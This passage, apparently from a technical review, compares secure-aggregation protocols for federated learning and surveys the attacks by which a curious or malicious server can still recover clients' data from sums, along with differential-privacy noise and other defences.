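To keep the error out of the result, clients multiply their updates by a scale factor before masking them. With a factor of 10, the updates 5 and 12 become 50 and 120. Working modulo 1,000, the clients subtract their masks and send 95 (50 − 955) and 592 (120 − 528). The server adds these numbers and the mask 484 to get 171, also modulo 1,000. Dividing by 10 and ignoring the remainder gives 17, the correct sum.

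*NFSA* (Zhou, 2026) shows that the error can grow in proportion to the number of clients, so the scale factor has to be larger than that number. With 1,000 clients, this adds about ten bits to every entry of the update.

#### LERNA, OPA and Willow

Three protocols use this idea with one message per client in each round, but they organise their committees differently.

LERNA (2023) starts with a setup phase in which every client communicates with the committee. According to Zhou, each committee member then has to handle several gigabytes of data, which is a lot for a phone.

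OPA, from 2024, needs no such phase. In each round, the server picks a new committee from the clients, and every client sends it shares of a new key along with the masked update. The version that protects against malicious participants works as long as less than a third of the committee is missing or corrupt. The main burden is calculating the masks. With keys of 2,048 numbers, a mask for 100,000 entries takes about 205 million multiplications. *DisAgg* reports leaving OPA out of a test on a model with 1.1 million parameters because OPA needed too much memory.

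Willow, also from 2024, keeps the same committee. Each client encrypts its update with a key and encrypts the key so that only the committee can decrypt it. Both kinds of encryption are additive, so the server can add the encrypted keys and the committee only has to decrypt their sum. If some committee members disappear, the others recover the missing members' shares in a second round of decryption. The committee also needs two rounds of messages to set up its keys. Zhou considers Willow better suited to one-off statistics than to long training, because it isn't clear how to avoid repeating this setup.

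### NFSA and the committee's traffic

In OPA, each committee member has to download a share from every client before adding them up. Zhou's NFSA protocol, published in November 2026, avoids these downloads by splitting each share a second time.

Suppose two clients have the shares 12 and 15 for the first committee member, whom Zhou calls a decryptor, and calculate modulo 101. Each client has agreed on a seed with this decryptor through Diffie–Hellman, and for the current round the seeds produce the numbers 70 and 44. The clients subtract these numbers from their shares and send the results, 43 and 72, to the server, which keeps them instead of forwarding them. The decryptor can generate 70 and 44 by itself, so it needs only the list of clients whose updates have arrived. It returns the total, 114, or 13 modulo 101. The server adds 43, 72 and 13 to get 128, or 27 modulo 101, which is the sum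 of the two shares, without ever seeing 12 or 15.

Decryptors can be offline while clients send their updates. If one disappears permanently, the server can still rebuild the sum of the keys as long as enough others respond to meet the threshold.

NFSA also reduces the clients' work by packing several entries of an update into one number. For example, a client can encode the entries 5 and 3 as 16, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 11 and 3 when divided by 13. A second client can encode the entries 4 and 7 as 59. The two numbers add up to 75, which leaves remainders of 9 and 10, the sums of the entries. This works as long as each sum stays below its divisor. Each client then needs only one mask entry for both values and adds the extra bits for rounding errors only once.

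Zhou simulated both protocols with 100 clients, five decryptors and a text model with 818,000 parameters, using a version of OPA without protection against malicious participants:

| | OPA | NFSA, two entries packed | NFSA, four entries packed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's computing time | 26.2 seconds | 12.8 seconds | 6.5 seconds |
| Client's traffic | 5.8 MB | 5.0 MB | 4.6 MB |
| Decryptor's traffic | 19.25 MB | 0.19 MB | 0.19 MB |
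| Server's computing time | 85.6 seconds | 43.5 seconds | 22.5 seconds |

The decryptors' traffic falls a hundredfold because each decryptor handles one total instead of 100 shares, one for each client. OPA can also shorten its shares by packing them, but this requires a committee much larger than five.

A committee of five is risky if the server picks it from ordinary clients. If the threshold is three and 10% of all clients collude with the server, about one in 117 randomly chosen committees would include at least three colluders, who could help the server unmask every update in that round. This would happen about four times in 500 rounds. The decryptors can be separate machines, as Zhou suggests, but the clients have to trust whoever runs them.

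NFSA protects users' data only if all participants follow the protocol. Packing also makes it harder to check that a client's values are within the allowed range, because each packed number combines several values.

### *DisAgg* and the return to shared updates

*DisAgg* doesn't use masks. Clients split their updates into secret shares, as in the simplest protocols based on Shamir's scheme, but share them only with a committee of clients called aggregators, who don't contribute updates in that round. Each of the other clients encrypts one share for every aggregator and sends the shares through the server. Each aggregator adds up the shares it receives and returns the total, and the server uses these totals to calculate the sum of the updates.

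Packing keeps the clients' traffic low. In one test, updates had 10,000 entries and each polynomial contained 100 of them, so a share was 100 numbers long. A client sent a total of 22,000 numbers to the 220 aggregators. With 100 full-length shares, it would have sent a million.

The paper calls the protection information-theoretic because an attacker with too few shares learns nothing, even with unlimited computing power. This applies to colluding aggregators. But the server handles all the encrypted shares, so protection against it still depends on Diffie–Hellman.

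The researchers compared the protocol with OPA in a round with 100,000 clients and 100,000 entries per update. They measured the computing times and estimated the transfer times for typical 5G connections:

| | OPA | *DisAgg* |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | 51.0 seconds | 14.0 seconds |
| Client, computing | 27.8 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
| Client, data transfer | 6.9 seconds | 13.6 seconds |
| Committee member, computing | 0.2 seconds | 18.8 seconds |
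| Committee member, data transfer | 1.2 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| Server, computing | 211.2 seconds | 8.9 seconds |
| Total | 298.3 seconds | 65.3 seconds |

The new protocol was 4.6 times as fast overall. With shorter updates, it was 3.2 times as fast for 10,000 entries and 10% faster for 1,000.

The lead also depends on how well OPA runs. The server's calculations took up 71% of OPA's time, and a company could probably speed these up by adding processors, but it can't do the same for the aggregators, which are users' devices. The version of OPA tested also seems to have been slow. Its clients took about as long for 100,000 entries as Zhou's did for 818,000, although both teams used similar server processors. A faster implementation could reduce the lead considerably.

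For a million clients and a million entries, the paper predicts that *DisAgg* would be 25 times as fast as OPA. This figure comes from a model, not a test. In the fastest configuration, each aggregator would download more than 12 GB per round, compared with about 32 MB for each of OPA's committee members. A larger committee could cut each aggregator's download to about 269 MB and still leave *DisAgg* three times as fast as OPA, but 269 MB is a lot of data for a phone that happens to be picked.

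Slow connections are a particular problem for this design. In a simulation with 100 clients, 10% of them on 3G, *DisAgg* was slower than OPA when the server waited for everyone. It was faster when the server treated the 3G clients as dropouts, but doing so lowered the model's accuracy by about 1.5% after 30 rounds.

### How the designs compare

The table compares the protocols for a round with 1,000 clients, 100 of which disconnect before sending their updates. In protocols that use neighbours, each client has 100. The table excludes the messages for exchanging public keys and choosing neighbours. The threshold is t.

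| Protocol | What each client sends | Masks the server has to rebuild | Messages per client | Dropouts the recovery can tolerate | Colluders it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 protocol | masked update, short shares for all clients | 90,900 | 3 | 1,000 − t clients | t − 1 clients |
| SecAgg+ | masked update, short shares for its neighbours | 9,900 | 3 | 100 − t of a client's neighbours | t − 1 of a client's neighbours |
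| LightSecAgg | masked update, long shares for all clients | 1 | 3 | 1,000 − t clients | fewer than t clients, depending on the packing |
| *Flamingo* | masked update, encrypted seeds and short shares | 9,900 | 1 | less than a third of the committee, including colluders | less than a third of the committee, including dropouts |
| OPA | masked update, key shares for the committee | 1 | 1 | less than a third of the committee, including colluders | less than a third of the committee, including dropouts |
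| NFSA | masked update, key shares that stay on the server | 1 | 1 | all but t committee members | t − 1 committee members |
| *DisAgg* | packed shares of the update | 0 | 1 | all but t committee members | fewer than t committee members, depending on the packing |

LERNA and Willow also need one message per client, and the server removes a single combined mask.

The protocols with committees make ordinary dropouts easier to handle, but they concentrate the work and the trust in fewer devices. In the 2017 protocol with a threshold of 501, the server would need help from 501 clients to learn more than the sum. With a committee, it needs help from only enough of the committee's members, so the committee has to be large enough and randomly selected. In its tests, *DisAgg* used committees of several hundred members to keep the chance of too many colluders below one in a trillion. This calculation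 assumes that the server picks the members honestly. A malicious server could fill the committee with accomplices, so *DisAgg* recommends a public source of randomness if the server might be malicious.

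## What can the server still learn from the sum?

Secure aggregation is meant to keep the server from learning anything about the clients' updates beyond their sum. In the security proof, the simulator receives the sum as input, so the proof doesn't cover anything the server can infer from the sum.

The attacks on batches also work on sums. If every client takes one training step, the sum of their gradients is the gradient of one large batch that contains all their examples. *SPEAR++* recovered 150 images from one client's gradient, so in the same network it should be able to recover ten images from each of 15 clients. Secure aggregation hinders such attacks only by making the batch larger. *Gradient Disaggregation* (Lam, Wei and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect using gradient matching and one photo per client. The quality of the best reconstruction fell from 36.5 dB with a single client's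 gradient to 18.8 dB with the sum of two, 13.9 dB with four and 6.1 dB with 32.

The server also can't tell whose data it has recovered. Bonawitz and colleagues give the example of a keyboard model, where the server may learn that someone in the group typed a certain word, but not who. If the word is a surname or the name of a small town, the server may be able to guess who typed it.

Some entries of the sum may come from a single client. If only one client of a keyboard model typed a rare name, only its update has non-zero numbers in the embedding table's row for that name, and the sum contains those numbers unchanged. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues, 2025) proposes extra masks that a committee removes only from entries to which at least t clients have contributed. However, counting the contributors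 requires each client to reveal to the server which of its entries are non-zero. Suimon and colleagues consider this a minor risk and protect only certain fully connected layers. If the method were applied to the embedding table, it would reveal which words each client typed, which ordinary secure aggregation hides.

### Subtracting the other clients

With only two clients, each can work out the other's update. In the example from the beginning, the weighted updates added up to 520 and the example counts to 400. The second client contributed 40 and 100 of these, so it can subtract them to get 480 and 300, which makes the first client's update 480 / 300 = 1.6. If the second client knows how many examples the first client has, it doesn't need the totals, because it can calculate the average update from the old and new models.

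*Privacy Threats Analysis to Secure Federated Learning* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2021) shows how a participant can continue from there when the model is a linear regression. The participant compares the other client's gradients from two successive rounds. In the toy model, the gradient was −16 at w = 1 and −3.2 at w = 2.6, so it rose by 12.8 while w rose by 1.6, or 8 per unit of w. For this model, that rate is always 2x², so the attacker can work out that x is 2 or −2 without knowing the label. With many examples and features, the attacker gets sums of products of the inputs, which narrow down the data but don't always determine it.

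In larger groups, a server can compare two rounds whose members differ by one client. Suppose three clients send the updates 5, 12 and 9 in the first round, and clients 1 and 2 send the same updates again in the second while client 3 is absent. The sum falls from 26 to 17, which reveals client 3's update of 9. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (So, Güler and colleagues, 2021) gives another example, in which clients 1 and 2 take part in the first round, 2 and 3 in the second, and 1 and 3 in the third. With the same updates, the sums are 17, 21 and 14. Adding the first and third and subtracting the second gives 10, which is twice client 1's update.

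In practice, updates change between rounds because the model changes and clients often train on different batches. If clients 1 and 2 send 4 and 10 the second time, the sum is 14, and the server gets 12 instead of 9. The error is the total change in the other clients' updates. If each of n other clients' updates changes independently by about 10% of its size, the error is about √n × 10% of an update. With nine other clients, that is 30%. With 99, the error is about as large as the update the server is trying to recover. Changes that all the clients share add up even faster.

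Subtraction therefore works best in small groups, with a low learning rate and clients that use all their data in every round. A server that breaks the protocol could also keep the model fixed. Phones are fairly safe from subtraction because each probably takes part only once. Hospitals and companies take part more often, but if they all join every round, the server has no sums with different members to subtract. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) relies on this. A participant could find out that one of the companies had used a certain training example, but not which company, as long as all of them took part in every round. If one company missed a single round, that could be enough to reveal which company had used the example.

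### Combining many rounds

Each round gives the server another equation, the sum of the participating clients' updates. If the updates of all N clients stay the same from round to round, N independent sums are enough to calculate every update. Jinhyun So and colleagues prove that when the server picks a fixed share of the clients at random each round, N rounds almost certainly provide enough equations if N is large. In a simulation with 120 clients and 12 per round, the server could isolate an individual client's update after almost 120 rounds.

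They also tested this on a real model whose updates did change slightly. Forty clients trained a network on handwritten digits, eight at a time, and the server combined the sums from 40 rounds run after the model had stopped improving. The average squared error was 0.17% of the squared length of a client's model, which makes the error about 4% of the model's length. But the server already knows most of that model because it sent it out, and a client's update late in training may well be shorter than the error. The test therefore doesn't show that a server could recover updates accurately enough for gradient inversion.

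So and colleagues suggest dividing the clients into small fixed groups whose members take part together or not at all. With groups of six, the server can never get anything more specific than the sum of six updates, however many rounds it combines. Groups of six did not reduce accuracy in their tests on CIFAR-10 (65.0%, compared with 64.6% for random selection), but groups of 12 reduced it to 55.7%, because one unavailable client kept its whole group out of the round. If a client disconnects partway through a round, the server has to treat the rest of its group as missing too.

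#### Working out who took part

Lam and colleagues consider a server that can't tell which clients contributed to each sum but knows how often each client trained, for instance that one trained three times in rounds 1 to 5 and twice in rounds 6 to 10. The server has these counts because operators collect them to check that training doesn't drain users' batteries.

The server writes the sums in a table with one row per round. It then looks for each client's participation record, a column with a 1 for every round the client joined and a 0 for every other round. Every column of the table is a weighted sum of these records. The server can therefore test a possible record much as *DAGER* tests tokens, by checking whether it lies in the span of the observed columns. Ten rounds allow 1,024 possible records, but only 100 fit the counts in the example. Once the server has all the records, it can solve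 the equations for the clients' average updates.

The server needs more rounds than there are clients, because otherwise the span contains every possible record. With 1,024 clients, 10% of them taking part in each round, and counts for every ten rounds, the server recovered every record from 2,048 rounds but could not do so from 1,024.

These results assume that the server keeps the model fixed, which a curious server wouldn't do. In a supplementary test, Lam and colleagues let the model change normally, with 100 clients, 200 rounds and a learning rate of 0.001. They varied the batch size, the amount of data and the number of passes over it, but the outcome depended almost entirely on how many steps each client took:

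| Local steps per round | Participation records recovered |
|---|---|
| up to 16 | 100% |
| 32 | 30% to 52% |
| 64 or more | 0% |

With a learning rate ten times higher, the attack usually failed even after a few passes. A curious server can therefore separate the updates only if training is slow. It also needs counts for individual clients. According to Google's 2019 description of its system, the logs contain no personally identifiable information, which might make such counts hard to obtain.

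Kerkouche, Acs and Fritz (2023) later made the attack more selective in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*. They separate only a few linear features of each client's update, rather than the whole update, and use them to decide whether the client has certain data. Because the features are linear, the server can calculate their sum across clients from the sum of the updates. They train a separate detector for each round and combine the results. This identifies which clients have the data more accurately than separating the full updates first.

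### How well a large group hides one client

Even a single sum reveals something about each client. In *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measure this leakage using mutual information, the average number of bits the sum reveals about one client's data. For one-step training, they derive an upper limit inversely proportional to the number of clients. In their experiments, leakage fell with larger local batches and rose with additional rounds.

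Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024) are less optimistic in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*. They point out that nobody can calculate the limit's value because it contains an unknown term. They instead test whether a server can tell which of two possible updates, x or x′, a client sent. In the sum, the other clients' updates act like random noise added to that client's update, and this noise roughly follows a bell curve if there are many other clients.

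How easily the server can tell the two updates apart depends on the distance between them relative to the noise. If the entries are independent and the noise in entry j has variance vⱼ, this distance is

Δ = √(Σ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)² / vⱼ)

If the server is equally likely to make either kind of mistake, it guesses wrong with probability Φ(−Δ/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the two updates differ by 1 in each of d entries, and each of n other clients adds noise with a variance of 1. Then Δ = √(d/n). With 100 other clients, the server makes these errors:

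| Entries in the update | Δ | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 48% |
| 100 | 1 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 10 | about 1 in 3.5 million |

The other clients' updates hide each entry of a client's update well, but the server can combine the little it learns from thousands of entries. The same simplified model is also consistent with Elkordy and colleagues' result. If the client's update varies as much as the others, the server learns about 0.007 bits from each entry, or about 72 bits from 10,000 entries. Ten times as many clients would reduce these amounts to a tenth, but most machine-learning models have far more parameters than any round has clients.

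Ngo and colleagues ran the test on two small models, one with 210 parameters for census data and one with 7,850 for handwritten digits. Each round had 60, 70 or 90 clients. The server simulated 25,000 updates to estimate what the other clients would send, and used the real sum to choose between the two candidates. On the census data, both error rates could be as low as 0.5% at the same time, and they were even lower on the digits. Increasing the number of clients from 60 to 90 hardly helped.

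The test shows that other clients' updates can't replace a formal privacy guarantee, which has to hold for unusual clients too. Despite the paper's title, it doesn't show that a server can find out whether a particular person's record is in the data. The server in the test already has both candidate updates in full, and Ngo and colleagues chose the most easily distinguishable pair out of 1,000 or 5,000 simulated updates. Adding one record usually changes an update by much less than the difference between those two.

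### Recovering sentences from a sum

The attack by Shrikanth and colleagues recovers the text itself. The attacker is a client who follows the protocol and sees only the shared model before and after each round.

The attacking client first calculates the other clients' average gradient. Suppose three clients train the toy model with η = 0.1, and the shared parameter goes from 1 to 1.6. The average gradient is (1 − 1.6) / 0.1 = −6, so the three gradients add up to −18. If the attacking client's own gradient was −4, the other two add up to −14 and average −7. A curious server can skip most of these steps because secure aggregation gives it the sum directly.

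The attacker then repeats four steps:

1. It lists the tokens in the other clients' text by looking for non-zero rows in the gradient of the embedding table.
2. It builds possible sentences from these tokens, one token at a time. Training moves a token's row in the output table towards the model's internal state just before that token. The attacker can calculate this state for any beginning of a sentence, so it prefers the tokens whose rows match best. It also takes into account how likely the model considers each continuation, and keeps the four best partial sentences for each starting token.
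3. It calculates the gradient that each finished sentence would have produced and compares it with the observed one, token by token. If a client trained on the sentence, the observed rows are the calculated ones multiplied by a common factor, which comes from the averaging. The attacker accepts the sentence only if at least three tokens give nearly the same factor and one of them is near the end. Otherwise, it might accept a sentence that is missing its last words.
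4. It multiplies the gradients of all accepted sentences by their factors, subtracts them from the sum, and starts again with what is left.

A token that occurs in several sentences usually fails the third step, because its row mixes their gradients. If the attacker subtracts one of those sentences, the token may remain in only one other sentence, which the attacker can then verify. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack on images also uses subtraction to make progress.

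In the main test, four clients each trained Pythia-160M on 32 film-review sentences of 16 tokens. The sum contained 2,048 tokens, 2.7 times the model's hidden dimension of 768. The attack recovered 51 of the 128 sentences on the first pass and another 49 over seven later passes, and it accepted no wrong sentences. Above the rank limit, it recovered at most 80.2% of the sentences. It worked on sums with up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension. It also recovered names, phone numbers and a message about a medical appointment from emails of the energy company Enron.

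Spreading the text over more clients made little difference. With 512 sentences of eight tokens, the attack recovered 43% when they came from 64 clients and 41% when they came from four. So under secure aggregation, the amount of text in the sum matters more than the number of people who wrote it. *DAGER* recovered no complete sentences in any of the tests, but this exaggerates the gap between the attacks, because *DAGER* can't recover the last token of a sentence in this kind of training, and a sentence missing that token counted as a failure.

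#### Where the attack fails

The success rate falls towards zero in the largest tests, which had up to 65,536 tokens. The attack also does worse on long sentences. With 32 emails, it recovered everything at lengths up to 48 tokens but much less at 96, where a third of the sentences it accepted were wrong. On GPT-2, which lacks the structure that the full method needs, a simpler version accepted 57 sentences across all the tests, of which only 38 were correct.

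The attack also relies on the sum being a plain average of gradients, all calculated at the parameters the server sent out. It recovered nothing when the server used FedAdam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter before updating the model. FedAdam protects users only from other clients, because a curious server has the sum before making the adjustment.

Several local steps should also cause problems, because the later gradients are computed at different parameter values. Yet Shrikanth and colleagues report the same success rate in 20 settings with different learning rates and numbers of steps. This is surprising because the method's checks tolerate errors of only about 0.5%, and the result may hold only if the parameters hardly change during local training.

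Clipping had no effect on recovery, but random noise reduced it to zero at every level tested. A little noise may still not be enough, since *TIGER* recovered text from noisy gradients where *DAGER* had failed.

### Hiding each client with noise

Differential privacy gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on which attacks exist. Take any two groups of clients that differ by one client, and any set of possible results E. A method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

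P(result in E, first group) ≤ e^ε × P(result in E, second group) + δ

With ε = 1, for example, one client's participation can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely, apart from a small probability δ. In Ngo and colleagues' tests, plain sums offered almost no protection by this measure. Even with ε = 7, which allows a factor of about 1,100, δ was above 10%.

To get a useful guarantee, each client clips its update to a maximum length C, and random noise with a standard deviation of σ is added to every entry of the sum. Two possible updates from the same client are then at most 2C apart, so Δ is at most 2C/σ, however many parameters the model has. With σ = 4C, Δ is at most 0.5, and a server trying to tell the two updates apart is wrong at least 40% of the time. The guarantee weakens as a client joins more rounds, because Δ can be √k times as large after k rounds. A client that joins 100 rounds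 therefore needs ten times as much noise for the same protection.

#### Splitting the noise among the clients

With secure aggregation, each client can add only a small part of the noise before masking its update. The server sees only the sum, which contains the full amount of noise. If the server added the noise instead, it would see the exact sum first. The sum would contain far too much noise if each client added enough to protect its own update, as in the earlier tests on single updates.

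When independent random numbers are added, their variances add up. If the noise in the sum must have a variance of σ² and there are n clients, each client adds noise with a variance of σ²/n. For example, if σ is 10 and there are 100 clients, each adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. If each client instead protected itself with a standard deviation of 10, the noise in the sum would have a standard deviation of 100. In general, splitting the noise among the clients reduces its standard deviation in the sum by a factor of √n, compared with each client adding the full amount.

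The noise must be made of whole numbers because the masks work modulo R. One option is Skellam noise, the difference between two Poisson-distributed counts. If both counts average 0.5, the noise has a variance of 1. The sum of 100 such numbers is also Skellam noise, with a variance of 100, so its privacy is easy to calculate. *On Using Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning with Multiple Local Steps* (Heikkilä, 2024) notes that this is an advantage over the discrete Gaussian, another common choice. *SoK* points out that in some protocols with additive keys, the small errors left after removing the masks can serve as the noise.

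#### What dropouts do to the variance

When a client disconnects, its share of the noise is missing from the sum. If 100 clients each add noise with variance σ²/100 and 33 of them drop out, the noise in the sum has a variance of only 0.67σ². Its standard deviation is 18% lower than planned, which weakens the privacy guarantee. Colluding clients cause the same problem because they know their own noise and can subtract it.

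Developers can plan for this by dividing σ² by the smallest number of honest clients they expect to remain. The table shows how much noise the server can't remove, as a multiple of σ², if the round starts with 100 clients:

| Each client adds | Everyone stays | 33 drop out | 33 drop out and 33 others collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ²/100 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| σ²/67 | 1.49 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| σ²/34 | 2.94 | 1.97 | 1.00 |

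The last row is always safe, but if no clients drop out, the noise has a standard deviation 71% higher than necessary. Alternatively, several servers can generate the noise together and add it once to the finished sum, so client dropouts don't affect the amount of noise. *SoK* finds that most systems still have the clients add the noise because this takes the least computation.

### What the noise costs

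The average update contains less noise when more clients take part, because the noise in the sum stays the same while the server divides by a larger number. With σ = 4C and 100 clients, each entry of the average has noise of 0.04C. In a model with a million parameters, this noise has a total length of about 40C, while the average update is at most C long. With 10,000 clients, the noise is only 0.4C long. Training can still succeed with a lot of noise, because the noise points in a different direction each round and partly cancels out, but this is difficult when the model is large and the group is small.

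In Guo and colleagues' tests, each of 20 clients had to add enough noise to protect itself, and even the best method lost about 18 percentage points of accuracy on photos. Splitting the noise among the clients would make it about 4.5 times smaller, which should recover some of that accuracy, though they didn't test this. Even very large systems have trouble with fully local noise. According to *SoK*, one of Google's systems for collecting usage statistics missed a signal shared by a million users, despite billions of reports.

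Hospitals and banks need a different guarantee, because they want to protect each patient or customer rather than the institution. The usual method clips the gradient of every example, and *SoK* reports that a simple implementation can make training 200 times slower. If an institution takes S local steps before sending an update, one example can affect every step. Its influence on the update can then be as large as S × C, and a simple calculation would require S times as much noise. Until recently, institutions had to choose between sending an update after every step and adding enough noise to protect each institution.

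Heikkilä shows that this isn't necessary under certain conditions. Each client adds a little noise at every local step, and Heikkilä counts the combined noise from all clients at that step, even though the server sums the updates only at the end of the round. With a limited number of rounds, this raised accuracy by about 16 percentage points on small pictures of clothing and about four on both CIFAR-10 and census data. The guarantee assumes a curious server and honest clients. If the clients are curious too, each can remove its own noise, so the others have to add slightly more.

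## What if the server breaks the protocol?

The security proof for a curious server assumes that the server tells clients the truth. The server must pass on the public keys that clients sent, correctly report which clients disconnected, and give everyone the proper model. Clients act on this information, so a malicious server can lie to make them reveal more than the sum.

### Invented clients

Suppose client 1 joins a round with 99 fake clients created by the server. Client 1 agrees on masks with them and gives them shares of its key and its self-mask seed. The server now holds all these shares and can remove every mask from client 1's update. A higher threshold doesn't help, because the server controls all the share-holders.

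Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this with a public-key infrastructure, a register that clients can consult and the server can't alter. Each client registers a long-term key for digital signatures. At the start of a round, it signs the public keys it has just created, and the other clients check the signature against the register before they send any shares. The server can't sign for a registered client, so it can't replace that client's keys with its own. The clients also encrypt their shares so that the recipient can detect any change to a message. The server can then only withhold messages or lie about who has disconnected.

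The register must be independent of the server, and its operator must check that each key belongs to a real device. Otherwise the server could register thousands of fake phones, which would count as colluding clients. *Flamingo* suggests a key transparency log, a public record designed to make false keys easy to detect.

Without a register, clients would have to trust the server to pass on the first public keys honestly. The 2017 protocol creates new keys in every round, so the server would have to pass them on honestly each time, which *Flamingo* describes as practically impossible to guarantee.

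### False reports about dropouts

To unmask client 3's update, the server needs both the client's key and its self-mask seed. Each honest client reveals a share of only one of them, depending on whether the server reports that client 3's message arrived. A malicious server can try to collect shares of both by telling some clients that client 3 is missing and others that it is present.

With 100 clients and a threshold of 40, this attack would work. Forty clients would provide enough shares for client 3's key, and another 40 would provide enough for its seed. In general, the server needs t shares of each kind, or 2t in total, while n clients reveal at most one each. The threshold must therefore be above n/2 to prevent the attack. With a threshold of 51, the server would need 102 shares but could get at most 100.

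Colluding clients reveal both of their shares. If c clients collude, the server can collect up to n + c shares, and the condition becomes

2t > n + c

If up to about a third of the clients may collude, a threshold above 2n/3 is enough. With 33 colluders among 100 clients, the server can get 133 shares, but with a threshold of 67 it needs 134.

#### Why clients also compare lists

The threshold keeps the server from rebuilding both secrets of one client, but the server could still learn the sum of a smaller group's updates by giving clients conflicting lists of who is present. Clients refuse to continue if their list has fewer names than the threshold. With 100 clients and a threshold of 51, each list can therefore declare 49 clients missing. If the server sent every client a different list, it could collect 4,900 key shares, enough to rebuild 96 keys. It could then remove the masks that connect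 the other four clients to the rest and learn the sum of those four clients' updates.

The 2017 protocol prevents this with an extra round before the clients reveal any shares. Each client signs the list it received, and the server passes the signatures on. A client continues only if at least t clients have signed the same list. The server would need 2t signatures to get two different lists accepted, and honest clients sign only one list, so the same thresholds rule this out. A server that sends contradictory lists also risks getting no sum.

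The proof for this version needs a stronger assumption. A malicious server can choose which users to report as missing after it has received the masked updates. By then, the simulator in the proof has already fixed its invented updates, which may not fit the server's choice. Bonawitz and colleagues solve this by assuming a random oracle, an idealised random function whose outputs the simulator can set afterwards. They prove only that the updates stay private. A malicious participant can still distort the result or make the round fail.

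In SecAgg+, the server can lie about a client's whole neighbourhood. Neighbours therefore compare their lists, but this gives a weaker guarantee than a comparison among all clients. According to *Flamingo*, if 20% of 5,000 clients drop out and another 20% are malicious, the server may learn separate sums for two groups of clients.

In *Flamingo*, only the committee compares lists. Each committee member, or decryptor, signs its list and continues only if it receives matching lists from at least two thirds of the committee. It also checks that enough clients remain and that their pairwise masks still connect them all.

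### Different models for different clients

None of these checks cover the model. In a proof of secure aggregation, the clients' updates are fixed inputs that the server can't influence, but in federated learning, clients calculate their updates from the parameters the server sends. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that a server can exploit this even if the aggregation protocol is perfect.

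In their first attack, the server sends the proper model to one target and a disabled model to everyone else. In the disabled model, the ReLU neurons output zero for any input, so the gradient is zero too. Suppose client 3 is the target and has an update of 9. Clients 1 and 2 compute updates of 0 instead of 5 and 12, so the sum is 9. The masks still cancel, so the server learns client 3's exact update and can start gradient inversion on it. The attack needs only one round, however many clients take part, and also works if they take several local steps.

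Pasquini and colleagues conclude that secure aggregation adds no security against a malicious server. This is true if clients train on whatever they receive, but clients could easily notice that an update is almost all zeros and refuse to send it. The server would then have too few participants to remove the target's masks. The target can't detect the attack by itself because its own model looks normal.

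The second attack is much harder to notice. The server uses it to check whether a photo it already has is in the target's batch. It alters the target's model so that two parameters get a non-zero gradient only if the batch contains that photo or something very similar. In everyone else's model, the gradient of these two parameters is always zero. The change is hard to spot because the two parameters make up only about 0.0007% of the network tested, and zeros are common in honest updates too. The attack never missed a photo that was present, and false alarms were rare. It was about 99% accurate for batches of up to 128 images.

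Noise for differential privacy still helps if the clients add it themselves, because the disabled model removes their updates from the sum but not their noise. If the server is supposed to add the noise, it can leave it out.

In a 2026 attack by Gong and colleagues, the server gives each client a model with a different small set of active convolutional filters. Each client's data then affects a separate part of the sum, so the server can read many clients' data at once. In a test with ten clients and a small convolutional network, the reconstructions averaged 53.7 dB for 320 images in total and 51.9 dB for 640. At that quality, the typical error is smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary digital photo.

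#### Masks that depend on the model

Pasquini and colleagues propose making the masks depend on the model. Each client in a pair feeds their shared seed and the parameters it received into a pseudorandom function. In practice, clients can replace the full parameters with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any parameter changes.

Suppose this gives clients 1 and 3 the mask 71 for the proper model and 26 for the disabled one. If client 1 has the disabled model and client 3 the proper one, client 1 adds 26 and client 3 subtracts 71. The masks don't cancel, so the server gets a random-looking total. If everyone has the same model, the masks cancel and the server gets the sum as usual.

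This takes no extra messages. The clients could instead each sign a hash of the model and compare hashes through the server, but that can require another round. Both methods need the register of public keys, because otherwise the server could invent the other clients.

Neither method suits systems that send out different models on purpose. Suimon and colleagues mention personalised federated learning, where each client gets its own version, and asynchronous training, where clients start at different times and so work on different versions.

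### One harmful model for everyone

Clients can use the hash to check that they all have the same model, but not that the model is harmless. If the server alters the model so that the sum of the updates leaks data, and sends it to everyone, the hashes still match, the masks cancel, and the server gets that sum.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Scale-MIA*, demonstrated such an attack by changing only the model's parameters, not its architecture. Earlier attacks on large sums of updates added layers at the start of the network, which clients would probably notice. In *Scale-MIA*, the server sets the parameters so that a fully connected layer inside the network keeps the images' contributions separate. The server can then calculate the network's internal description of each image from the sum. A second network, which the server has trained on similar images, turns these descriptions back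 into pictures.

The attack needs only one round and can recover hundreds of images. Shi and colleagues put the number at more than 1,024, compared with 50 or fewer for the passive attacks they list. The number of neurons in the fully connected layer limits how many images the server can recover, and their quality depends on how closely the server's own images resemble the clients'.

Two attacks from 2026 need less preparation or recover more:

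- Gong and colleagues don't need similar images. They rely on the fact that natural images compress well, which lets the server work out a full picture from an incomplete internal description. In their comparison on CIFAR-10, this gave 85.0 dB for batches of 128 and 37.1 dB for batches of 256, while *Scale-MIA* reached 28.3 and 27.1 dB.
- Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi also tested an active version of their attack that recovers one image and subtracts it. The server adjusts mainly the biases in the first layer, which controls how many images activate each neuron and keeps the process from stalling. Batches of 256 had largely defeated the passive version, but the active one recovered 98% of a batch of 300 without any additional data, and more than 90% of batches of several hundred on many datasets when the server had one batch of similar data.

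These figures come from single-batch gradients, but the attacks should work equally well on sums of one-step updates that cover the same number of images.

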